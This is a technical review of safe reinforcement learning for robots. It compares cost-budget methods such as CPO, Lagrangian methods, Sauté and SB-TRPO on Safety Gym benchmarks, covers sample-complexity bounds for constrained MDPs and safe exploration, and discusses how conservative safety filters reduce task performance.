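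Limiting the average cost is appropriate when costs add up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, consider a limit on total cost suitable for energy use, but say that preventing accidents requires a limit at every decision. Wagner and colleagues, who reject positive budgets for catastrophes, add that the budget is often actually a training setting. The average cost that algorithms needed to make progress was about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the easiest. A budget set at such a level has little to do with the risk that people would accept.

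Zhang and colleagues explain why setting the budget to zero, the obvious remedy, often fails. An agent can easily break this limit somewhere in an episode of a thousand steps, and the total cost doesn't show which action caused the violation. The agent then either stops improving at its task or keeps exceeding the limit.

### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

Most of the evidence comes from two related sets of simulated tasks. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Jiaming Ji and colleagues extended it into Safety Gymnasium in 2023 and added SafePO, a library of standard algorithms.

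In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal, push a box to a goal or drive around a circle. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and move forwards or backwards, while Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate. Both sense nearby objects with a simulated lidar. The obstacles include vases, pillars and hazards, which are areas the robot can drive through at a cost. Their layout changes in every episode, and the harder levels contain more of them. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so its return can be negative. Safety Gymnasium also has velocity tasks, where robots such as the one-legged Hopper must move forwards without breaking a speed limit.

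Episodes last 1,000 steps and continue after a violation, and the customary budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, a robot can use the whole budget by spending 25 steps in hazards in every episode, or by spending 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. The safety probability is zero in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

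The 2019 release included results for Lagrangian methods and CPO. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in their own tests for *GUARD*, a later benchmark. Lagrangian methods gave up reward to reduce cost, most visibly with a four-legged robot called Doggo. CPO earned almost as much reward as unconstrained training but was less safe than the Lagrangian methods.

### A budget for every episode

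Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, kept the positive budget but required every episode to meet it. They observed that an ordinary policy doesn't know how much of the budget it has spent, so it behaves the same way whether it has spent nothing or nearly everything. Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step

new z = (z − cost)/γ

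where γ is the discount factor for cost. In their experiments with the method γ was 1, so z was simply the amount left. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more, and a fixed penalty at every step once z is negative. Because only the environment changes, any standard learning algorithm can use the method.

If exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must keep every episode within budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that as a finite penalty grows, the best achievable values converge to those under an infinite penalty. In practice, on a double-pendulum balancing task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly episodes, but penalties of 10,000 and more increased it again, probably for numerical reasons.

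The pendulum task also shows that an average can hide unsafe behaviour even when only the starting position is random. CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the budget on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes.

Quantiles show this spread. The 90% quantile is the cost that nine in ten episodes do not exceed. The next table gives results for Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and for a simplified Point Goal task with one unsafe region near the goal. All the methods build on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

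| Method | Reacher, budget 10: mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Point Goal, budget 20: mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.2 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| CPO | 9.9 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Lagrangian | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| PID Lagrangian | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 52 | 60 |
| Lagrangian with a limit on the worst 1% | 7.8 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
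| Sauté | 4.5 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

*Episode costs during training, from Sootla and colleagues.*

On Reacher, every constrained method kept its average cost below 10, but all of them except Sauté exceeded 10 in about a tenth or more of episodes. Sauté lost little performance. Its average return on Point Goal was 2.77, compared with 2.96 for the Lagrangian method, a difference smaller than the spread of the results.

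The Point Goal results are better evidence about average budgets than about the algorithms. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the cost an unconstrained agent incurs, and in these runs that agent averaged only 16. The methods with an average budget of 20 could therefore meet it with almost no improvement in safety. They did meet it, but a tenth of their episodes still had a cost of 52 or more.

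Sauté's zeros are 99% quantiles, so they leave out the worst 1% of episodes. If at most one episode in a hundred had any cost and the overall mean was 0.19, the average cost of those episodes must have been at least 19. In separate tests of saved policies, a few episodes exceeded the budget. The method also permits 20 steps in the unsafe region in every episode, which is more suitable for managing a battery than for avoiding collisions. For a battery, it also helps that an engineer can change the budget after training by changing the starting value of z. A pendulum policy trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

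### Conditional value at risk

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between limiting the average and limiting every episode. CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. If C is the cost of an episode and q is the share of episodes that count as the worst, then

CVaR = min over ν of ν + E[max(0, C − ν)]/q

where the best value of ν is the cost at which the worst share begins.

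The earlier robot, which strays into a forbidden zone on one trip in a hundred at a cost of 50, has an average cost of 0.5. Its CVaR at 5% is 10, because one in five of its worst 5% of trips costs 50, and its CVaR at 1% is 50. CVaR equals the ordinary average when q = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as q shrinks, so a designer can choose q according to how serious a bad episode would be. A CVaR limit of d also ensures that at most a share q of episodes cost more than d.

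The fifth row of the table shows a Lagrangian method that limited the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes. On Point Goal it nearly eliminated the average cost over all episodes and kept a return of 2.90. But the 99% quantile of its cost was 33, so the worst 1% averaged at least 33, exceeding the method's limit of 20. On Reacher it was less safe than the Lagrangian method that limited the ordinary average, though Sootla and colleagues note that none of the Lagrangian methods converged there. The average over the worst 1% is hard to estimate because only one episode in a hundred contributes to it.

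### How SB-TRPO reduces cost

Wagner and colleagues keep the average but set the budget to zero, and they change the route by which training gets there. Their algorithm, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO), solves this problem at each update:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − β(C(πₖ) − cₖ), with π close to πₖ

Here πₖ is the current policy, cₖ is the lowest cost of any policy close enough to πₖ, and β is the safety bias, a number between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 16, a safety bias of 0.75 requires a cost of at most 17. Within that limit, the update can increase reward. With β = 1, the update must reduce cost as far as possible, as CPO does when its budget is zero and cannot be met.

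The small problem in which CPO gets stuck shows why the difference matters. An agent earns a reward for entering a room, where it then takes either a harmless action or a risky one. The best policy always enters and never takes the risky action. Suppose the agent starts by entering in half of all episodes and taking the risky action in half of those, or 25% of the total. It can lower this figure by entering less often or by taking the risky action less often once inside. The fastest reduction does both. For a certain step size, it lowers the probability of entering to 0.43 and the probability of then taking the risky action to 0.36, which brings the figure down to about 15%. CPO keeps making updates of this kind.

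With β = 0.75, the agent only has to reduce the figure to about 18%. A step of the same size can do this by lowering the probability of the risky action to 0.34 and raising the probability of entering to 0.52, which makes the agent safer and earns it more reward.

For neural networks, SB-TRPO approximates this update. It computes one step that raises reward fastest and another that lowers cost fastest, then mixes them:

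step = (1 − μ) × reward step + μ × cost step

SB-TRPO mixes a reward step with a cost step, giving the cost step the smallest weight μ that achieves the required reduction in cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, the mixture lowers cost whenever a local reduction is possible, and lowers reward only if the cost step works against it. In their test on Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates mostly lay 60 to 70 degrees from the direction of fastest reward growth. CPO's updates lay at around 90 degrees or more, so they did little or nothing for reward.

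### Eleven methods with a budget of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten algorithms from SafePO on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They set every cost budget to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps from five random starts. The results on the hardest level of Point Goal show the trade-off between safety and task performance.

| Method | Type | Safety probability | Return | Average cost |
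|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | CPO with a barrier around unsafe policies | 0.88 | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | Constrained update | 0.86 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| RCPO | Lagrangian | 0.85 | 0.0 | 12 |
| PCPO | Reward step, then correction | 0.81 | −1.6 | 18 |
| CPPO-PID | PID Lagrangian | 0.81 | −2.3 | 17 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.1 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | Partial cost reduction | 0.68 | 2.4 | 18 |
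| P3O | Penalty | 0.64 | 0.1 | 36 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Lagrangian | 0.47 | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | Simplified constrained update | 0.34 | 6.5 | 88 |
| CUP | Reward step, then correction | 0.15 | 7.2 | 110 |

*Point Goal, level 2, from Wagner and colleagues.*

The six methods that were safer than SB-TRPO had returns that were close to zero or negative. In videos of the similar Car Goal task, robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO stayed away from the area where they were supposed to work. The three methods with higher returns than SB-TRPO had violations in more than half of their episodes.

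Wagner and colleagues combine the two measures into "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO scored 1.6. FOCOPS scored 2.2, although two-thirds of its episodes were unsafe, because it earned so much in the rest. SB-TRPO comes first only among methods with a safety probability of at least 0.5. That threshold is reasonable, but someone who needs 0.85 would find no useful policy in the table.

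SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy the customary budget of 25, yet 32% of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. Average cost also doesn't show which tasks are safer. TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 6.3 on both Car Push and Swimmer Velocity, but its safety probability was 0.89 on the first and 0.33 on the second.

On easier tasks, SB-TRPO reached a safety probability of 0.99 on Car Circle and 1.0 on Hopper Velocity. CPO was equally safe on Hopper and earned a return of 880 against SB-TRPO's 860, so a zero cost budget doesn't always prevent it from performing the task. Navigation is harder partly because the robot incurs a cost only when it touches something, so it learns nothing from a near miss. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use, so they partly agree with supporters of safety filters.

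### Raising the budget to 15

Wagner and colleagues then gave four of the ten baselines a budget of 15. The next table shows the change on three of the four tasks they tried.

| Method | Car Circle: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: safety probability | Point Goal: safe reward | Swimmer Velocity: safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.99 → 0.54 | 1.0 → 8.3 | 0.86 → 0.69 | −1.3 → 0.3 | 0.99 → 0.001 |
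| C-TRPO | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.5 → 11 | 0.88 → 0.66 | −2.2 → 1.2 | 0.97 → 0.009 |
| RCPO | 0.90 → 0.61 | 10 → 9.4 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.67 → 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.44 | 11 → 6.8 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.1 → −0.2 | 0.33 → 0 |

*Results with a budget of zero, then 15, from Wagner and colleagues.*

Swimmer shows most clearly that an average cost budget can fail to keep individual episodes safe. Once the agents were allowed to break the speed limit a little, they did so in almost every episode.

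Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the larger budget made the baselines less safe without substantially improving reward. This holds for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on Car Circle, but CPO and C-TRPO went from barely attempting the task to doing it well. On Point Goal, RCPO with a budget of 15 also came fairly close to SB-TRPO. Its safety probability was slightly higher, and its safe reward was 1.0 against SB-TRPO's 1.6. A positive budget can therefore make a method work when it fails with a budget of zero. But the engineer has to find the right budget by trial and error, and the resulting safety probability has no obvious relation to the budget chosen.

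### Comparisons between budgets and shields

Sauer's master's thesis at Saarland University, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), compared two budget methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with three shields. These shields learn from experience, so they lack the guarantees of a shield built on a known model. In SEditor, one network proposes actions and a second edits them. SPICE learns a model of the environment and uses it to correct actions that look unsafe over the next few steps. A variant, SPICE-CSC, rejects actions that a learned critic predicts to be dangerous.

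Sauer ended each episode at the first violation and gave that violation a cost of 1, so the budget limits the probability of an unsafe episode, as it does for the delivery robot. The main budget was 0.394, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps when each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure. On the navigation tasks, SEditor's return was often 20% to 30% higher than that of the other methods, and its cost stayed near the budget. CPO had the second-highest return and the lowest cost. PPO-Lagrangian did no better than the same algorithm without a safety constraint. Sauer found "no obvious winner" between the two families.

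The ranking depended on the limit. When Sauer repeated Point Goal with stricter limits, CPO and SEditor both met a limit of 0.25, but only CPO met 0.1, and CPO's return fell as the limit tightened. Neither could solve the task at 0.01. A designer would therefore choose the shield (SEditor) if failure in a quarter of episodes is acceptable, but the budget method (CPO) if the most they can accept is a tenth.

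Tuning can matter as much as the choice of family. Sauer spent up to 96 hours tuning each algorithm on each navigation task, but kept the same settings for the stricter limits. On a simpler driving task, small changes in settings determined whether an agent reliably reached the goal or reliably crashed. SEditor also had much larger networks than CPO. Wagner and colleagues ran the ten baselines with SafePO's default settings, but chose SB-TRPO's safety bias after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9. Changing only how SB-TRPO estimated the value of actions raised its safe reward on Point Goal from 1.6 to 5.0 and cut its safety probability from 0.68 to 0.51.

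CPO's results carry over poorly from one benchmark to another. Zhao and colleagues also set the target cost to zero, and in their tests CPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained training but had difficulty staying safe with complex robots. In the tests by Wagner and colleagues, it was among the safest methods but earned almost no reward on the harder tasks.

The ranking of methods also depends on the type of robot. *GUARD* covers eight algorithms and robots ranging from arms and drones to walking machines. With arms, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, while learned safety layers, which correct each action before execution, did well on both reward and cost. With legged robots, Lagrangian methods were the safest, and the safety layers failed badly on a four-legged one because they couldn't predict its costs accurately. Zhao and colleagues rank the safety layers ahead of the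 other families on cost in one passage and behind them in another.

Some apparent differences in safety come from how it is measured. Zhao and colleagues divide each method's cost by that of an unconstrained agent. Most methods looked safer by this ratio when the hazards chased the robot than when they stood still, but the chase also raised the unconstrained agent's cost, so the ratio could fall even if a method's own cost rose. Sauer found that CPO was safer than SEditor on Point Goal across five training runs, but that SEditor was slightly safer when he tested only the best run of each.

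A simulator or a good model can matter more than any of this. Oh and colleagues' filter avoided every violation while they trained the task policy, but it relied on running the simulator forwards, which none of Sauer's shields could do. Even a learned model can help. SPICE, which learns one, had about 29 violations during training on a task with one obstacle in a fixed place, compared with 1,140 for CPO and more than 61,000 for PPO-Lagrangian. But its return was lower than CPO's, and Sauer had to leave it out of the Safety Gymnasium tests because its model-learning software couldn't handle the lidar readings.

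These benchmarks therefore compare budget methods with learned approximations of a filter, not with the provable filters that researchers in formal methods recommend. They also leave out release tests. On Point Goal, all eleven policies in the comparison by Wagner and colleagues would fail a test that required at least 95% of episodes to be free of violations, since even the safest, C-TRPO, avoided violations in only 88% of episodes.

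## How much data a strict guarantee requires

The safest policies in the Point Goal comparison earned almost nothing, and the experiment can't show whether more training would have helped. Theorists have studied a simpler version of this question: if a good safe policy exists, does an agent need more data to find it than it would need without a safety constraint? Oh and colleagues' theorem about perfect filters doesn't answer this because it covers only long-run return.

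Most of these results guarantee, with high probability, that the expected cost is within the budget. They measure the learning loss as the amount of data an agent needs to bring its return within ε of the return of the best policy within the same budget.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Let R* be the best return within a cost budget of d. An algorithm can aim for either of two goals:

Relaxed feasibility: R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d + ε

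Strict feasibility: R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≤ d

Strict feasibility still limits only an average, so it is not a hard constraint.

Suppose the delivery robot has estimated the collision probability of the short route as 0.05, with a possible error of 0.005 either way. If it may exceed its budget of 0.02 by 0.002, it can take the short route on 40% of trips, because its collision probability per trip is then at most 0.022. If it may not exceed the budget at all, it must assume that the short route's collision probability is 0.055 and take that route on at most 36% of trips, which lowers its return from 7.6 to 7.45. To get closer to 7.6, it needs a better estimate, which requires more data.

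### Why the Slater gap matters

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent asks about. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. With S states, A actions and a discount factor of γ, the number of simulator calls needed is, up to constants and logarithms:

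Relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

Strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here ζ is the Slater gap, the margin by which the safest available policy stays under the cost limit. The relaxed figure equals the minimum for a problem with no constraint, so adding a limit that the agent may slightly exceed requires no extra data. The strict figure is larger, and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with less data in the worst case.

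The algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, builds a model from the samples, and applies a Lagrangian method to the model. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit slightly so that errors in the model don't rule out the best policy. For strict feasibility, it tightens the limit so that those errors don't lead it to accept a policy that exceeds the original limit.

Tightening the limit by Δ lowers the return. The agent can meet the tighter limit by using the safest policy for a share Δ/ζ of the time and the best policy for the rest. This reduces the expected cost by at least Δ and loses at most Δ/ζ times the largest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ). Keeping this bound on the loss within ε requires a margin Δ no larger than ε(1 − γ)ζ, so the agent must estimate its costs to within about that amount. The data needed grow with the inverse square of the allowed error.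 Replacing ε with ε(1 − γ)ζ in the relaxed formula therefore gives the strict one.

The lower bound depends on the same quantity. An error of ε(1 − γ)ζ in the estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the limit, and an agent that rejects that policy may earn a return that is lower by ε. The proof uses a family of SA + 1 problems that differ only in a few transition probabilities. Any algorithm that achieves strict feasibility on all of them must collect enough samples to tell them apart.

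Imposing several constraints at once may require even more data. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the algorithm and find that its data requirement grows in proportion to the number of constraints for a relaxed guarantee, but with the cube of that number for a strict one. Three constraints would multiply the relaxed requirement by 3 and the strict requirement by 27. The cube can probably be avoided, since an earlier algorithm that they cite has a strict bound that grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, although its dependence on γ is worse.

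### Learning from episodes

A robot on a real street can't ask what would happen in a state of its choice. It has to get there first. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this makes surprisingly little difference. For episodes of H steps, with rewards and costs again between 0 and 1 per step, their algorithm needs this many episodes, up to constants and logarithms:

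Relaxed: SAH³/ε²

Strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

ε and ζ now refer to totals over an episode. Both figures match lower bounds that hold for any algorithm, and the strict bound corresponds to the one for learning with a simulator.

A strict guarantee requires H²/ζ² times as many episodes as a relaxed one, where H is the horizon and ζ is the Slater gap. With a horizon of 20 steps and a gap of 2, the ratio is 400/4 = 100. For a grid world with 100 squares, four moves and ε = 1, the formulas then give 3.2 million episodes for the relaxed guarantee and 320 million for the strict one. If the gap is 0.2, the ratio is 10,000 and the strict guarantee requires 32 billion episodes.

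With a budget of zero, the gap is also zero and the strict formula gives no finite number. This is expected, because no finite number of accident-free episodes can prove that an accident is impossible. Guaranteeing a hard constraint therefore requires some knowledge of the system besides the data.

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study systems that run forever and limit the average cost per step. With a simulator, the requirements are

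Relaxed: SA(B + H)/ε²

Strict: SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²)

In these formulas, H bounds how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost, apart from the long-run average. It is not an episode length. B bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it will keep revisiting. The upper bounds need an extra condition on the variance of returns, and the matching lower bound for the B term covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

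The ratio of 1/ζ² is equivalent to H²/ζ², because ζ is now the gap per step instead of the total over H steps. A gap of 2 over 20 steps is 0.1 per step, and 1/0.1² is 100, the same as 20²/2².

The strict guarantee of Wei and colleagues limits only an average over policies. Their algorithm returns a collection of policies, and the system draws one at the start and follows it forever. A delivery company could therefore meet the limit with a fleet in which 40% of robots always take the short route, even though each of those robots would exceed the limit for the rest of its working life.

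### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The factor of 100 applies to the hardest problems of a given size, and an ordinary problem may be much easier. In the general argument, the delivery robot's loss in return per unit of safety margin can be as high as 10/0.02 = 500, because the largest return is 10 and the Slater gap is 0.02. The true loss is 80, the value of the Lagrange multiplier. The margin can therefore be about six times wider, which reduces the data needed by a factor of about 39. With a budget of 0.10, the limit wouldn't bind, and strictness would add almost no difficulty.

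An engineer can also meet a strict limit by accepting a lower return instead of collecting more data. If an algorithm for relaxed feasibility aims at a limit of d − ε, its policy stays within the real limit of d, and it needs no more data than an unconstrained problem does. However, the tighter limit can reduce the return by up to εH/ζ. With ε = 1, H = 20 and ζ = 2, the loss could be as much as 10, half of the largest possible return. In the worst case, a designer has to accept a small violation, a lower return or a longer period of learning.

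The bounds apply to problems with few enough states to list in a table, so they are of little use for deep reinforcement learning. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' Goal task had 72 sensor readings. Even if each reading had only ten possible values, there would be 10⁷² states, and a bound proportional to the number of states S would be useless. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so it may need far less data. The theorems don't predict how much less, or how much longer CPO or SB-TRPO must train when the budget shrinks.

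### When a safe episode cancels an unsafe one

Some of the data that an agent collects on a real system may be accidents, so it matters how safe the agent is while it learns. Theorists usually measure this with regret, the total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best safe policy. For safety, the shortfall is the amount by which the expected cost of each episode's policy exceeds the budget. There are two ways to add it up:

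Weak regret: Σ (C(πₖ) − d)

Strong regret: Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

Weak regret lets a safe episode cancel an unsafe one. When the delivery robot's Lagrange multiplier swings around 80, the robot exceeds its budget by 0.03 in 40% of episodes and is 0.02 under budget in the rest. Over 1,000 episodes, the excess is 400 × 0.03 = 12 and the unused budget is 600 × 0.02 = 12. The weak regret is therefore zero, but the strong regret is 12 and keeps growing as the robot runs.

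Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that all earlier bounds for efficient algorithms of this kind allowed such cancellation. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues also allows it, because their measure adds up violations across episodes before discarding negative totals. Their strict guarantee covers only the final policy, a random mixture of those used in training.

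An earlier algorithm by Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) also avoided cancellation. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, they proved that its strong regret grows only with √K, but it required too much computation at each step. The 2024 algorithm needs less computation. It adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. At a multiplier of 80, the bonus breaks the tie between mixtures of the delivery robot's two routes, so the policy can converge to a single mixture. That mixture is slightly wrong, so the algorithm uses a weaker bonus when it has more episodes to learn from.

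The resulting bound on strong regret is proportional to K^0.93, so the share of episodes that exceed the budget by any fixed amount must fall towards zero. The guaranteed decline is extremely slow, because halving the average excess that the bound permits takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the plain algorithm kept violating the limit while the new one settled on a safe policy. Müller and colleagues had to choose the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have taken too long to show any benefit.

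### Why the agent needs a safe place to start

Even this algorithm guarantees safety only in most episodes. An agent that starts with no information about its environment can't be guaranteed to be safe in the first one. For example, before its first trip, a delivery robot with no data can't rule out that the short route is deadly, that the long route is, or that a lorry will hit it at the depot. Any first action would put it over budget in one of these cases. Müller and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the problem, which no algorithm can overcome without further assumptions.

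The usual assumption is a safe policy to begin with. *DOPE*, by Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), requires a baseline policy whose expected cost is known and below the budget. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Follow the baseline policy for a fixed number of episodes and record what happens.
2. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, with a margin of error for each.
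3. Raise the estimated cost of actions that the agent has rarely tried, and raise their estimated reward too.
4. Among all models that fit the data, find the model and policy with the highest return that keeps the raised cost within the budget.
5. Run this policy for one episode, then repeat from the second step.

The raised cost is pessimistic: the increase is large enough to cover the model's errors, so a policy that meets the limit under the model also meets it in the real environment. Pessimism alone would keep the agent close to the baseline forever, because unfamiliar actions would always look dangerous. The raised reward and the favourable model are optimistic and give the agent a reason to try those actions as far as the budget permits.

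An agent can explore an unknown danger while staying within a safety budget. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the long route is safe but knows nothing about the short one. It can still take the short route on 2% of trips, because its expected number of collisions per trip would be 0.02 even if every short trip ended in one. After 5,000 trips, it has tried the short route about 100 times and had about five collisions, so it can be fairly confident that the collision probability there is below 0.10. It can then take the short route on 20% of trips and learn about it ten times faster. The robot learns about collisions by having some, so the method is safe only in the sense that it stays within the budget, and a budget of zero would rule out the short route entirely.

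Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm uses is within the budget. The regret in return is at most proportional to

SH³√(AK)/(d − d₀)

where d₀ is the expected cost of the baseline. The first step lasts for about S²AH⁴/(d − d₀)² episodes. In one of their tests, a device streams media through a buffer with 21 possible levels and may use a fast connection for half of its ten time steps on average. The baseline uses it for one step. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes before the agent may try anything new.

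In this test and a simpler one with three states, *DOPE* never violated the limit. An algorithm without pessimism violated it substantially. A third algorithm, optimistic about reward but not about the model, was safe but stayed with the baseline for so long that its regret was much higher. A less cautious baseline reduced the regret of *DOPE* slightly.

### Safe exploration beyond small problems

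Continuous problems need different methods. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) calculate how many episodes an agent must collect before each update for a safe policy to remain safe afterward, with a probability the user chooses. The update can also correct a policy that slightly exceeds the safety limit. Each time, the algorithm searches the changes it estimates to be safe for the one closest to the change that would raise return fastest.

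A strict guarantee can require many episodes. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and its total cost lies between 0 and 20. By the paper's inequality, estimating the expected cost to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 295,000 new episodes. The algorithm can reuse episodes from earlier policies, but the theory assumes that every policy takes every action with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.1, the weight of an old episode could be as high as 10²⁰, so old data barely tightens the worst-case bound. The performance guarantee is also weaker than in small problems. The policy converges to a point where no small safe change improves it to first order, which may be far from the best safe policy.

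Vignola and colleagues guarantee safety in every episode, given a prior model and a safe starting policy, and they also prove a result about near-optimal return. Their algorithm draws many random versions of the system that are consistent with the prior model, and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the real system. The agent must also choose policies that help it learn about the system, until it could no longer learn enough from any safe policy to justify running it.

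A learner that changes its policy only in small steps and never leaves the safe region ends up with a return close to the best among the policies it can reach that way. This restriction can permanently lower its return. A car that has learned to pass an obstacle on the left may never discover that the right is faster, because gradually shifting its path from left to right would take it through the obstacle.

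The number of versions needed for the proof also grows very quickly with uncertainty about the system. For a system with four state variables and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 9,000 versions if the bound on the prior model's error is 2, and at least 200 million if it is 3. The researchers report that far fewer are enough in practice. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, their algorithm stayed within the limit at every update and reached a near-optimal return, while a variant that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

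The method was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The car started from a policy trained on recorded drives and made 60 decisions a second. Over three runs, it earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within its limit on the energy lost in collisions. The proof doesn't cover this result because the car used a set of neural networks instead of the statistical model in the theorem.

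## How imperfect safety filters reduce task performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect safety filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run, but nobody knows how to build one for a drone or a humanoid robot. Practical filters block some safe actions, and even a perfect filter can make a task harder to learn. Practical filters still enforce safety as a hard constraint, provided that their models are right. A filtered agent's performance should be compared with that of the best policy that never fails, but for most robots nobody knows that policy's return, so experimenters usually compare filtered agents with unfiltered ones or with each other.

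### Verified sets that are too small

A filter must allow for the worst outcome that its model permits. The car's brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If its engineer doesn't trust the brakes and has the filter assume half that deceleration, the filter requires 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 m. The filter then limits the car to √(2 × 2.5 × 10), or about 7 m/s, at 10 m from the wall, although 10 m/s would have been safe.

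On an open road, the extra caution does not reduce performance. But if the car drives through fog and can see only 10 m ahead, it must always be able to stop within 10 m, so the assumption about the brakes limits its speed for the whole trip.

| Braking the filter assumes | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Top speed in fog | Time to drive 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (the true value) | 10 m | 10 m/s | 100 s |
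| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 8.9 m/s | 112 s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 7.1 m/s | 141 s |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m | 4.5 m/s | 224 s |
| 0 | No distance is enough | 0 | The car never leaves |

*The car in fog, ignoring the delay between decisions.*

A larger bound on disturbances puts the car in a lower row of this table, and the added trip time grows faster than the bound. Allowing for brakes that are weaker by 1 m/s² adds 12 seconds to the trip, and allowing for 4 m/s² adds 124 seconds. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme case as a vehicle "standing still at the side of the road forever".

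Coarse models have a similar effect. Suppose a filter rounds each distance down to a multiple of 5 m and each speed up to a multiple of 2 m/s, so that its errors are always on the safe side. A car 14 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s needs only 11 m to stop. The filter treats it as a car 10 m away at 12 m/s, which would need 14.4 m, and makes the car brake.

A finer grid would recover the lost states, but exact calculation on a grid is practical only up to about six state variables, and a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation make 12. Krasowski and colleagues note that set-based reachability analysis scales much better because it tracks whole regions of states, but it works only with regions of certain shapes.

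Engineers often use a convex set, one without dents or gaps, that fits inside the true safe set. This can rule out good options. If a post is straight ahead, a car may be able to pass it by steering at least 10 degrees to the left or right. A convex set that contained both options would also contain driving straight into the post, so the filter can allow only one side, which may be the longer way round.

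### Action aliasing

A filter can slow learning even when its safe set is exact. Suppose the car is 11 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and the filter replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The gentlest safe braking is about 2.44 m/s². Passengers prefer a steady stop, which needs about 4.5 m/s², so the reward is 10 minus the squared difference between the actual braking and 4.5.

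| Agent's proposal | Executed braking | Reward | Reward minus squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.44 m/s² | 5.8 | −14.0 |
| Hold speed | 2.44 m/s² | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2.44 m/s² | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Brake at 4.5 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 10 | 10 |

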